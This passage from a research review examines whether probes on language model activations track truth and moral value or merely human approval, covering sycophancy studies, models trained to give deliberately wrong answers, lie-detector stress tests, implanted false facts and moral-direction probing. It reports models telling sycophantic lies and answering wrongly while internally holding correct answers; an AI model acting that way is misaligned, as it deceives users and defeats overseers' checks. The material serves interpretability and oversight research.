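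Some of the switches may not have been lies, though. If someone with a doctorate in mathematics says that the answer is A, it can be reasonable to revise one's estimate, and a truth probe would be correct not to flag the new answer. But a probe fitted to the sycophantic examples detected them almost perfectly, so the activations do differ when the model defers to the user, in a direction that ordinary truth probes miss.

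Post-training seems to make truth probes worse at detecting sycophantic lies. Probes fitted to the non-ethical kinds of truth scored 0.74 on these lies in the base version of the 70B model, but 0.62 after post-training. In an 8B model, the score after post-training was 0.59. Training a model to be an assistant apparently makes it represent agreeing with the user against its earlier answer as less similar to saying something false.

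In another test, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies. A probe for truth should rank these examples backwards and score near 0, while a probe for what the user expects should score near 1. The existing probes again scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither reliably.

A single probe fitted to all the datasets did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has some fully general truth directions, alongside narrower ones. But "truth" may be the wrong name for what this probe found. In the dishonest-person data, a true statement counts as a lie, so a direction that fits both those labels and the ordinary ones can't be tracking factual truth. Steering along the general direction also made the model slightly worse at answering questions,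 while steering along the narrower ones made it more confident in correct answers. The model may therefore make little use of the general direction, even though a probe can read it.

Truth directions also vary with less interesting things. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They found that:

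- In layers 4 to 10, a probe fitted to statements like "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on similar statements and almost perfectly wrong on their negations. It generalised to negations only from the middle layers onwards.
- A probe that could check whether two listed cities were both in a given country scored 0.57 when it had to check a count over five cities. A probe fitted to the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was there but in a different direction.
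- Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one without the question.

The first of these findings is the most worrying for anyone who probes a single layer, because a researcher who tested only positive statements at layer 7 would have gotten excellent results despite finding the wrong feature.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

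Researchers can create cases where what a model states differs from what is true, rather than searching for them. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name is "Bob". On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. He judges a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words. Combining 12 datasets with 8 base models gave 96 quirky models.

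Suppose a researcher fits a probe to true and false answers using only Alice's prompts. The probe might learn which answer is correct or which answer the model is about to give, because these are the same for Alice. On Bob's prompts, they can differ. If the probe still identifies the correct answers there, it has found something that doesn't depend on what the model will write. If it makes Bob's mistakes, it has only been tracking the model's upcoming output.

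In the middle layers, the probes mostly stayed correct. In later layers, they sometimes followed Bob. Mallen and colleagues report their results as the share of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All three quantities are AUROC scores. The floor comes from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder version, the probe was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones. Averaged over the datasets, the floor was 0.53, the ceiling was 0.87 and the best probe scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap.

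Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% in this harder version. When Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the data, including Bob's, the share fell to 15%. This is a serious weakness, because label-free methods are meant for data that nobody can label.

The quirky models are good evidence that a model can hold the correct answer in a readable form while giving a wrong one. It is less clear how much this applies to popular belief. Bob's mistakes are mostly odd rules that the models learned in a short round of extra training, after they had already acquired their knowledge, whereas a real misconception is mixed into the pretraining text from the start. The dataset closest to a real misconception was about regional capitals, where Bob assumes that the largest city is the capital. The models had trouble learning this mistake, so the floor (0.89) and the ceiling (0.93) were nearly the same,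 and the share recovered there is mostly noise.

For some datasets, including this one, the prompt also asks whether Bob *thinks* that a city is the capital. If Bob is mistaken, the correct answer about his belief differs from the correct answer about the city. These datasets therefore test fairly directly for the human simulator problem, by showing whether a probe tracks the facts or a simulated person's opinion of them.

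### Claims that people used to believe

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, came closer to testing popular belief itself. They had models play 15 historical characters, such as Charles Darwin and a generic Renaissance adviser, and wrote several kinds of statement for each. The two most relevant kinds are both false. The character and their contemporaries would have accepted *era-believed* statements, such as the claim that light travels through a substance called the aether. *Era-false* statements cover similar topics, but the character would have rejected them. Any difference between the two kinds must therefore come from something other than truth, ideally from what people of the era believed.

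With no character in play, a truth probe on Llama 3.3 70B gave the following average scores:

| Statements | True today? | Believed at the time? | Average truth score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Era-true | Yes | Yes | +0.41 |
| Era-believed | No | Yes | −1.10 |
| Era-false | No | No | −0.97 |

False claims that had once been popular scored no higher than other false claims. Sturgeon and colleagues then fitted a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.003. The model apparently has separate representations of truth and of what people of the time would have endorsed.

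The table is better evidence for this than the cosine. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity predicts rather poorly whether one probe will work on another's data, because activations vary a lot along a few directions and hardly at all along most others. A version that accounts for this predicted transfer almost perfectly. Two probes can therefore be perpendicular by ordinary cosine similarity and still give related scores. The second probe may also have learned something other than endorsement. Another language model wrote the two groups of statements from instructions that asked for superseded theories in one case and included fabricated claims in the other, so a probe could separate many of them by whether they sound like an old textbook.

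Prompting the model to play a character lowered the truth scores of era-believed statements by 0.91 and those of era-false statements by 1.88. The scores of the character's own beliefs therefore fell less than those of other falsehoods, but these beliefs still didn't score as true. Sturgeon and colleagues also used a scale on which 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 is the average score of true ones. On this scale, training the model on 300 answers in character raised the score of era-believed statements by only 0.05. When challenged, the trained model maintained the character's false beliefs 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true claims that the character would also have accepted.

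Heavier training had larger effects. Training a model on a written description of a character's outlook raised statements people of the era believed by 0.124, and the model defended them 62% of the time. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on flawed data leads to broadly bad behaviour, moved false statements about historical atrocities 0.28 of the way towards "true". Further training can therefore change which claims lie at the true end of a model's truth direction.

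The design's main weakness is that it separates truth from what people believed in 1882, but not from what people believe now. Sturgeon and colleagues counted a claim as false if modern scientific or historical consensus rejects it. A model that represented only the modern consensus would also score the aether low and produce the same table. Testing for this would require false claims that most people today accept.

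*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests whether probes can recover a model's *default belief* while the model plays a character who contradicts it. A default belief is what the ordinary helpful assistant consistently says when it has no incentive to lie. The researchers ask the assistant each question five times and discard the questions where its answers don't match the truth. This makes sense for detecting lies, since a model can't conceal knowledge it doesn't have. But it also discards every question on which the assistant shares a popular mistake, which are the questions needed to separate truth from popular belief.

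### Truth as agreement with most of the training text

There is some reason to expect a truth direction to follow the consensus. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data, and proposes how training could produce it.

Their account starts from the observation that falsehoods cluster. In a set of labelled news articles, about 2.1% of the events mentioned with certainty were said not to have happened. If these were scattered at random, two mentions in the same article would both be of this kind about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was roughly double that, at 0.09%. If one claim in a text is false, the next is more likely to be false too, so a model that tracks whether the text so far has been true can predict the rest better.

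Ravfogel and colleagues built a small artificial world to test this. Each training example states two facts, such as the capital of one country and the nationality of one person. With probability ρ both are correct, and otherwise both are filled in at random. A model that has worked out from the first fact which kind of example it is reading can predict the second one better. In the limit of very many possible answers, the average saving is:

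H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit when half of the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even the smaller saving was enough for a one-layer transformer to develop a direction separating true from false examples. The model memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and the direction appeared quite suddenly after about 7,500 batches.

The direction comes from comparing the next word in a text with the answer the model has memorised. After processing "the capital of France is", for example, the model retrieves its memorised answer before the next word arrives. If the two match, they largely cancel out, and if they don't, both leave a trace. A later step rescales the activations to a standard size, which lets a linear probe detect this difference. The process checks a claim against the model's memory rather than against the world, and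 that memory contains whatever the training text said most often.

Real models are far more complicated, and Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one possible mechanism, probably not the only one. They found that one of its predictions holds for Llama-3-8B. Putting two false sentences instead of two true ones before a factual sentence made the correct answer about 4.5 times less probable. Steering along the truth direction tended to raise that probability again.

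The artificial world has no popular misconceptions, because its false answers are random and each one is rare. Suppose instead that 70 of every 100 sentences about Australia's capital named Sydney. The small model would memorise Sydney, and its truth direction would mark Canberra as false. A large model could do better, because the texts that name Canberra are probably also right about other things, and a model that tracks which texts are reliable could give them more weight. It could also draw on text about where the Australian parliament meets. The artificial world leaves out such logical connections, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. So a large model's truth direction may be closer to the consensus of reliable sources than to a simple majority.

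Implanting false facts in models gives some further evidence. *Believe It or Not* (2025) did this either by further training or by stating the falsehoods in the prompt, and then applied truth probes. As the majority account predicts, the probes tended to score the implanted falsehoods as true, though more moderately in chat format than in multiple-choice format. The chat result is weaker evidence because the probes also gave the same falsehoods high scores in the original model, so they may simply work badly in that format. Urging the models to scrutinise their beliefs lowered the scores of prompted falsehoods more than those of trained ones, which suggests that training changes more than surface behaviour.

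### What carries over to values

Most of these designs can be adapted directly to value. Truth and probability were negatively correlated in the negated sentences, as benefit and approval would be in a set of honest warnings and flattering endorsements. A quirky model could be trained to rate answers by how much they help the user when the prompt names Alice, and by how much they please the user when it names Bob. Instead of claims that people believed in a particular era, a researcher could use medical treatments that harmed patients, including some that doctors of the time recommended, such as routine bloodletting, and some that they already condemned.

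The labels are harder to transfer from truth to goodness. Records can show where Australia's capital is, whether a patient died or whether a shop closed, but not how bad the death or closure was for anyone. That hardly matters for the doomed shop, where the verdict is obvious, but it matters a great deal when a man leaves a well-paid job for a poorly paid one that he loves. Records can't show whether the move was good for him, and asking people would make the labels depend on approval again.

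The labels on the ethical statements in Ying and colleagues' data record which conduct people generally recognise as ethical, and that is almost by definition what the population approves of. A probe that fits those labels perfectly may be detecting what is right or what people endorse, and further analysis of the same data could not settle which. The majority account makes this more pressing, because if a model learned "good" the way Ravfogel and colleagues think it learns "true", its goodness direction would represent what is approved of in most of the training text.

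Labels also explain much of the success with facts. A probe fitted to correct labels was unaffected by Alice's opinion of the film reviews, while the label-free methods tracked it. In the quirky models, probes fitted to easy questions still worked fairly well on hard ones, so a researcher who studies value could fit a probe to cases where the harm is beyond dispute and apply it to contested ones. But Mallen and colleagues could report that their probe recovered 75% of the gap only because they knew the answers to the hard questions. For contested questions of value, a researcher would have no agreed answers to compare with the probe's scores.

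## Moral and wellbeing directions fitted to human judgments

Most researchers who look for moral or wellbeing directions get their labels by asking people, so the labels record approval. These studies differ mainly in which other explanations they rule out, such as the topic of a text or the wording of a question.

### A moral dimension and a wellbeing component

In 2021 Schramowski and colleagues reported a "moral dimension" in BERT, an early language model from Google. The way the model arranged moral judgments matched people's views of right and wrong. The paper's title refers to "human-like biases" in such models, which is a claim about human opinion rather than morality itself.

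Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, looked for wellbeing instead. They used scenarios from the utilitarianism part of ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 short texts that several later studies also use. Crowdworkers wrote these scenarios and ranked them by how pleasant a typical person from the US would find them. For example, biting into a sour apple ranks above eating a laundry pod.

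Freire and colleagues fed these scenarios to an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and ran principal component analysis on the lists. They used the human labels only to decide which end of the first component was pleasant and where to put the threshold. This component ranked 73.9% of the test pairs correctly. A version of BERT trained on all the labels had scored 74.6%, and a classifier using 300 components reached 81.8%.

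The choice of texts probably explains much of why the direction of greatest variation, found almost without labels, lines up so well with pleasantness. The scenarios in this dataset are meant to differ in pleasantness, so it is likely to be one of the main ways they vary. On a random sample of web pages, the direction of greatest variation might instead have separated recipes from sports reports. Freire and colleagues acknowledge that picking such a dataset is itself a form of supervision.

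They didn't intervene on the component, so the result supports at most the decoding claim. Pleasantness is also only part of wellbeing. The man with the doomed shop would find the praise more pleasant to read than the warning, so an accurate pleasantness direction would score the praise higher, as a direction for his approval would. Freire and colleagues mention that the labels may miss long-term effects, which are the reason the praise is bad for him.

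### Directions for kinds of moral concern

Several 2026 studies examined how models organise morality internally. Two start from Moral Foundations Theory, the psychological theory that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started with short scenarios that psychologists had written for each moral concern, used another language model to expand the set to about 200 per concern, and had people check the results. They added a control set about breaches of social convention. The direction for care was the difference in means between the care scenarios and the others. They tested the directions on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by moral concern.

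In all seven base models, posts labelled with a concern scored higher along the matching direction than other posts. The separation was often modest. At the layer that separated the posts best, the AUROC was above 0.55 in every case, where guessing gives 0.5. Post-training made some directions more distinct, such as care in Llama-3.1-8B, and others less distinct, including all five in Qwen2.5-7B. Since the base models already had the directions, training on human ratings can't be their only source.

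Steering worked more reliably. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern, it shifted the model's answers on a standard moral questionnaire towards the chosen concern, roughly in proportion to the steering strength.

This is good causal evidence, but only for a descriptive representation. The directions encode which moral concern a text is about, not whether anyone in it acted well, so a story about cruelty and a story about kindness both count as being about care. Steering towards care may just make the model give care more weight when it fills in the questionnaire, as reading about hospitals might make a person do.

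In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) asked how such directions relate to each other. Working from hand-written examples, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote pairs of sentences in which one involved a moral concern and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. Automatic checks and a language model then filtered the pairs, so no human raters supplied labels. Reblitz-Richardson fitted a separate probe for each of six concerns (the five above plus liberty) in three small base models.

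The six directions were distinct but overlapped. Their average cosine similarity was 0.26 in the main comparison, against 0.013 for directions built in the same way for non-moral concepts. So the model seems to represent something common to all six kinds of moral text. This could be a general idea of morality, though Reblitz-Richardson notes that it could also be emotional charge, since moral sentences tend to be more dramatic than neutral ones. In either case, it distinguishes moral text from neutral text, which is different from distinguishing good from bad.

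Reblitz-Richardson also fitted probes to dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks the rules to relieve a dying patient's pain. Most of each dilemma's direction lay outside the plane spanned by the directions for its two concerns, though 2.7 times as much lay inside it as for mismatched pairs. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that the model represents the tension between the concerns and not a verdict. However, the probes were trained only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, which would not have made them pick up a verdict.

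Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, fitted probes to moral verdicts from all five parts of ETHICS, which cover duties, consequences, virtue, justice and commonsense morality. In Llama-3.3-70B, the probes reached about 95% accuracy on virtue and 84% on consequences, but they transferred poorly between parts. A probe trained on duties was right 67% of the time on virtue, and one trained on commonsense morality was right 51% of the time on justice, which is close to guessing.

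Xu and colleagues concluded that the models don't reduce ethics to a single good–bad dimension. But the parts of ETHICS require different kinds of judgment, such as whether an excuse is reasonable or which of two experiences is more pleasant. Even if a model had a general representation of goodness, a probe trained on one part could fail to transfer to another because the probe had learned to recognize a "yes" in only one format.

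Two checks that Xu and colleagues ran after submitting the paper make this worry more serious. When they reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning, the probes' predictions on the old and new versions correlated only weakly. Steering along the probe directions made the models favour option A or option B but didn't make their moral answers more accurate. They say that the probes depend partly on the benchmark's wording. High accuracy on ETHICS is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything moral, let alone that it represents goodness rather than approval.

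### Varying moral, grammatical and economic value independently

People call a deed, a sentence and a watch "good" in different senses. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models distinguish these senses. They wrote 68 sentences in which moral value and grammatical correctness vary independently. "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" describes a good deed in a grammatical sentence. Other sentences describe the same deed with increasing numbers of errors, and others describe terrible deeds, some in perfect grammar.

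Two groups of 67 people rated the sentences, one group for morality and the other for grammar, and seven models rated them for both. If raters keep morality separate from grammar, the two sets of ratings should be nearly uncorrelated.

| Rater | Correlation between moral and grammatical ratings |
|---|---|
| People | 0.05 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.33 |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 0.17 |
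| GPT-4o mini | 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 0.08 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.07 |

Only the first three models differed significantly from people. Sentences about bad deeds got lower grammar ratings, but bad grammar hardly affected the moral ratings. On a scale from −10 to 10, for example, Qwen gave a grammar score of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to one about funding clean water.

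A second set of 68 sentences placed an object of known price in the background of a good or bad deed, such as a watch on the wrist of a nurse during the kidney donation. When Qwen rated the objects on their own, its ratings correlated at 0.78 with their retail prices. When it rated them within the sentences, its ratings correlated at 0.24 with price and 0.73 with people's moral ratings of the deed. GPT-4o mini's ratings showed no such moral influence.

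One possible explanation is that weaker models misunderstand the task and treat any scale from −10 to 10 as a scale from bad to good. Cho and colleagues also computed difference-in-means directions for each kind of value in the three open models, using separate sentences. Activations along the grammar and price directions also depended on how moral the deed was. In some middle layers, however, the moral and price scores were strongly negatively correlated (−0.80 in one layer of Qwen), even though the model's final price ratings rose with morality.

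The ablation experiments are the most informative part. Removing the moral direction from Qwen's middle layers lowered the correlation between its moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68 on an independent set of scenarios. The direction therefore matters for the model's moral verdicts. Cho and colleagues also used a doubled version of ablation:

x − 2d(d·x)

This reverses the score along d instead of setting it to zero, so a score of 2 becomes −2. Reversing the score along the moral direction raised the correlation between Qwen's price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Grammar ratings improved too, and the other two open models showed similar effects. The price correlation was still well below the 0.78 for objects on their own, but the improvement shows that moral information had been interfering with the other judgments.

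Cho and colleagues found overlapping directions in both the base and post-trained versions of the open models. They suspect the overlap comes partly from the many uses of the word "good" and from human ratings that don't record why a rater preferred an answer. If so, directions for benefit and approval could easily overlap too, because the two are much harder to tell apart in ordinary text than morality and grammar.

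The design is excellent for separating moral value from grammar and price, but it isn't meant to separate moral value from moral approval. Its standard for moral ratings is the average rating from ordinary people, and all seven models' own moral ratings correlated with these averages at 0.91 or more. The direction that Cho and colleagues removed could represent how good a deed is or how much people would admire it, and removing either should reduce the influence of morality on the price ratings.

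### Moral content, judgment in general, or the word "morally"

The prompt "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" is about a moral issue, calls for a judgment of someone's conduct, and contains the word "morally". A model component that affects the answer might respond to any of these three properties. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, separated them in 14 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

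They wrote pairs of phrases that differ by only a word or so. In each pair, one phrase is better than the other by some standard, moral or otherwise.

| Standard | Better version | Worse version |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Comforting a crying child | Mocking a crying child |
| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before a trip | Forgetting the tent before a trip |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host at a party | Avoiding the host at a party |
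| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic | Trusting a surprising statistic |
| None (luck) | Winning the raffle | Losing the raffle |

Some pairs also concerned aesthetics, and others described things rather than people. Five annotators who didn't know the study's purpose rated most of the pairs, and Liga and colleagues kept 227 on which the annotators largely agreed. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how much a pair concerned morality, the moral pairs averaged 2.8 and the pairs about other norms averaged 0.2. Liga and colleagues gave the models each phrase followed by "is morally" or just "is". A model's verdict was the total probability it gave to 14 positive next words, such as "acceptable", minus the total for 14 negative ones.

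The study focused on *attention heads*, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. To measure a head's effect on a pair, Liga and colleagues ran the worse phrase through the model but copied in that head's output from the better phrase, and recorded how much the verdict changed. They then divided each head's effect by the total over all heads:

share of head h = |effect of h| / sum of |effects| over all heads

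In a first comparison with neutral prompts, 442 of the 512 heads in the smallest Llama model had significantly larger raw effects on moral prompts. Almost every effect was larger on those prompts, so the raw effects could have misled a researcher into calling nearly the whole model a moral circuit. Taking shares removes this common difference.

For each model, Liga and colleagues selected the ten heads that had looked most moral on an earlier set of pairs. On the new pairs, these heads had about the same share of the effect for moral judgments as for judgments about prudence, etiquette, aesthetics and evidence. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it. With "morally" in the prompt, disabling the heads (replacing their output with its average) removed a median of 23% of the preference for the better version on moral pairs and 28% on pairs about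 other norms. Disabling them also removed 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios in ETHICS, while disabling ten random heads removed 1–3%.

So the models seem to judge a cruel act and a rude remark with largely the same machinery. Steering gave the same picture. A direction computed only from non-moral norms shifted moral verdicts too, in all 14 models. (The Valence-Assent Axis, which other researchers derived from models' own verdicts, may be a related direction.)

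The raffle pairs help separate value from approval because nobody deserves credit for winning a raffle. If the heads tracked approval of conduct, they should matter less for these pairs. But when the word "morally" was left out, they accounted for the same share of the effect on raffle pairs as on judged conduct. This is some evidence that the heads handle what is good or bad for a person as well as what people praise or blame. They might still track approval in a broader sense, since people also react favourably to good luck, or something simpler, such as whether a phrase has pleasant or unpleasant associations.

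Another set of pairs keeps the harm the same but changes the victim, as in driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt versus your own. The models judged harm to others more harshly than harm to oneself in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and less harshly in none, so their verdicts depend on more than the amount of harm. Most people would also disapprove more of endangering the child, and many would say it really is worse. We would therefore expect this result whether the models represent what is good or what people would approve of.

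Another common method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, which approximates activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers often name features after the texts that activate them, but these names can mislead. Liga and colleagues found that the features that had distinguished moral from neutral prompts responded mainly to the word "morally". They were 70–99% as active on a phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" as on a moral phrase with the same ending. Without the word, they were nearly inactive even on moral phrases.

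The models represent which standard applies, but this information seems to contribute little to their verdicts. When asked what a phrase is "a matter of", they gave the highest probability to the annotators' standard 81–92% of the time. Removing the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by only 2–11% in seven of the eight models tested, and weakened other verdicts less or not at all.

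When the models had to choose between the two phrases by answering "A" or "B", disabling the ten heads had a larger effect than disabling any random set of heads in only about half of the models. The heads may therefore be involved more in producing words like "good" and "wrong" than in choosing between actions, which is what the use claim is about.

### Rules, consequences and the verdict

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) separated how a moral question is framed from its answer. One framing cites a social rule and asks whether an action is acceptable given that rule. The other asks whether the action is acceptable given its effects on those involved. Shi paired each framing with acceptable and unacceptable actions from ETHICS and two similar benchmarks, using equal numbers of all four combinations. Shi took the verdicts from these benchmarks.

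This comes closer than most moral probing to the distinction between approval and value. A social rule is roughly what people generally approve of, and an action's effects on those involved are roughly what make it good or bad for them. If a model estimated approval and value separately, it might use the first estimate to answer the question about social rules and the second to answer the question about effects.

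Shi fitted one probe to the framing and another to the verdict in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, scores along the framing direction correlated at 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict. Scores along the verdict direction correlated at 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the framing. The other two models gave similar results.

Much of this apparent separation follows from the design. Shi computed these correlations on the training examples, in which framing and verdict were unrelated by construction, so a probe that fits one well is unlikely to correlate much with the other. The framing is also visible in the question's wording. On the benchmark test set, a simple classifier that counted words predicted the framing perfectly without a language model.

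Shi wrote 32 newly phrased questions to test whether the framing direction captures more than wording. The probe classified 19 of them correctly (59%), while guessing would get about 16 and a hand-written list of keywords got 24. These results give little evidence that the direction represents a style of moral reasoning, and Shi describes it more modestly as sensitivity to framing.

Steering along the framing direction did change the models' verdicts. In Qwen it moved them about 2.3 times as far as steering along random directions at the same strength. Ablating either direction had almost no selective effect, which suggests that the model can reach its verdicts without them. Shi's proposed explanation is that the model holds the same information in several places.

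In ten scenarios, the rule and consequence framings have opposite correct answers. Before steering, Qwen answered 4 of the 10 rule questions and 8 of the 10 consequence questions correctly. Steering raised the rule score to 7 and left the consequence score unchanged. Shi acknowledges that ten scenarios are too few to establish much. In the main dataset, the framing didn't change the verdict, so a probe could fit those verdicts without distinguishing what the rules allow from what is good for the people involved.

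### Moral verdicts without human labels

If human labels bring approval in, an obvious remedy is to do without them. *Internal coherence maximization*, the method introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), has a base model label a dataset by itself. It starts from a few random labels and then repeatedly adds or changes labels to raise a score:

score = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other examples and their labels) − contradictions

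Here xᵢ is a text, yᵢ is its provisional label, and P is the probability the model assigns to this label given all the other labelled examples. The first term is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The second term counts contradictions, such as "A is better than B" together with "B is better than A", and α sets the balance between the two terms.

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied this method to moral judgments in four base models. They sampled 4,096 items from ETHICS and 2,024 yes–no claims from Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced judgments of everyday conduct. The method worked on the models' outputs, so it did not identify a direction to intervene on.

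On Norm Bank, the labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time in all four models, which was better than asking the post-trained versions of the same models directly. On the commonsense part of ETHICS, accuracy rose from 65% to 86% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 96% in Mistral-7B. The gains were smallest on judging which of two experiences is more pleasant, where Llama-3.1-8B rose from 52% to 60%.

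These results are good evidence that base models contain a consistent pattern close to ordinary moral opinion before anyone trains them on ratings. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the models have latent moral reasoning abilities. But the experiment still involves approval, even though it uses no labels in training.

The accuracy figures measure agreement with people. Alizadeh and colleagues describe Norm Bank as a record of its participants' views, not a moral standard. If the method had found a better morality than the participants', it would have scored lower.

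Popular opinion is also coherent. Suppose the dataset contains ten answers that praise doomed business plans. Someone who labels by benefit will call all ten bad, and someone who labels by the users' approval will call all ten good. Both sets of labels are consistent, and a model that has read nine labels from either set can easily predict the tenth. The score would favour whichever pattern is easier for the model to predict.

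*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* demonstrates the dependence on salience with an experiment in judging which of two poems is better, where "better" secretly meant that the poem mentions the sun. The method did no better than guessing, because coherence cannot reveal a standard the model doesn't already associate with the task. The method is therefore unlikely to find an arbitrary standard, but it could still find "what people approve of", which is not arbitrary and which a model trained on human writing has surely encountered.

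In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) list human beliefs among the features that might be more salient to a model than truth. In one test from this Anthropic work, most methods found political leaning or toxicity whatever the prompt asked for. In another, the model judged a right and a wrong solution to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This disrupted the methods more than extra punctuation or a change of tense. Similarly, in experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, contrast-consistent search often recovered a character's opinion.

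Canavan and colleagues used a procedure that needs less compute than internal coherence maximization and that earlier work had found about as accurate. In it, the model's labels from one round serve as examples for the next. They also tried combining several predictors, and mixing label-free training with labels from easier tasks. Both helped somewhat, but neither was reliable.

Another test by Alizadeh and colleagues shows how scoring by agreement can penalise a correct answer. The models had to affirm that various groups have the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Base models failed 12% of the time, and the coherence method failed 4.1% of the time. But the groups include people from North Korea, and the rights include freedom of movement within one's country. Rejecting the statement that North Koreans have this right may be an accurate description of the situation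 there. Failures were much rarer for statements that people *should* have the right.

### Agreement as the measure of success

Every study here that scores verdicts counts a verdict as correct if it matches human judgment. Suppose the human judges are right about 90 of 100 scenarios. A direction that perfectly tracked goodness would score 90%, and one that perfectly tracked the judges' approval would score 100%. Higher accuracy on such a test is therefore never evidence that a direction tracks goodness rather than approval, and near the top of the scale it is evidence that the direction tracks approval.

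Researchers also tend to discard examples on which people disagree. The ETHICS benchmark kept items on which, for example, four out of five workers agreed. Liga and colleagues applied a similar rule to their pairs, and Yu and colleagues kept only Reddit posts with clear labels. This is a sensible way to remove careless ratings, and it makes the labels depend less on any one rater's approval. But it also makes them more purely a record of what people in general approve of, and it leaves few cases where someone might reasonably argue that the majority is wrong.

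How much this matters depends on the subject. Norm Bank includes the claim that it is polite to quit a job without notice, and a survey is the right way to settle that. A survey is a much less reliable way to settle whether a man will be better off in two years for having opened a shop.

The price data of Cho and colleagues are the clearest exception to scoring by agreement. A retail price depends on what buyers will pay, but the researchers could use it to show that Qwen was wrong about the value of a watch without asking anyone's opinion. For the moral value of the deed described in the same sentence, they had only people's average opinion.

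## Directions found from the model's own verdicts and choices

Labels from people may record what people approve of, so a researcher can use the model's own answers as labels instead. The researcher asks the model to choose between two things, or to say whether it supports a statement, and looks for a direction that predicts its answers. But developers have usually already trained the model on human ratings, so its answers may still depend on its estimate of what people will like.

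### Turning choices into utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, with "A" or "B" as the only allowed answers. The outcomes came from a list of 500 that included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty, and becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. The researchers repeated most questions ten times. They also presented each pair in both orders, because models sometimes pick the same letter whichever outcome it stands for. Averaging over the two orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which counts as indifference. Averaging also made the data fit a single ranking much better.

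To get numbers from the choices, they used a *random-utility model*, in which the utility of an outcome x varies from one choice to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, so it is 50% when z is 0 and approaches 100% as z grows. A fitting procedure finds the averages and variances that best match the observed choices.

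Suppose there are three possible outcomes: the man whose shop is going to fail gets an honest warning (μ = 1), no answer (μ = 0) or praise (μ = −1). If every σ² is 0.5, the denominator is √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1.

| Pair | Difference in μ | Predicted share choosing the first |
|---|---|---|
| Warning or no answer | 1 | 84% |
| No answer or praise | 1 | 84% |
| Warning or praise | 2 | 98% |

If the model's actual choices look like this, its preferences are coherent, because one scale explains all three rows. If it instead chose the warning over no answer, no answer over praise, and praise over the warning, each 84% of the time, its preferences would be circular, and no values of μ would reproduce them. The formula's closest fit would be 50% for all three pairs.

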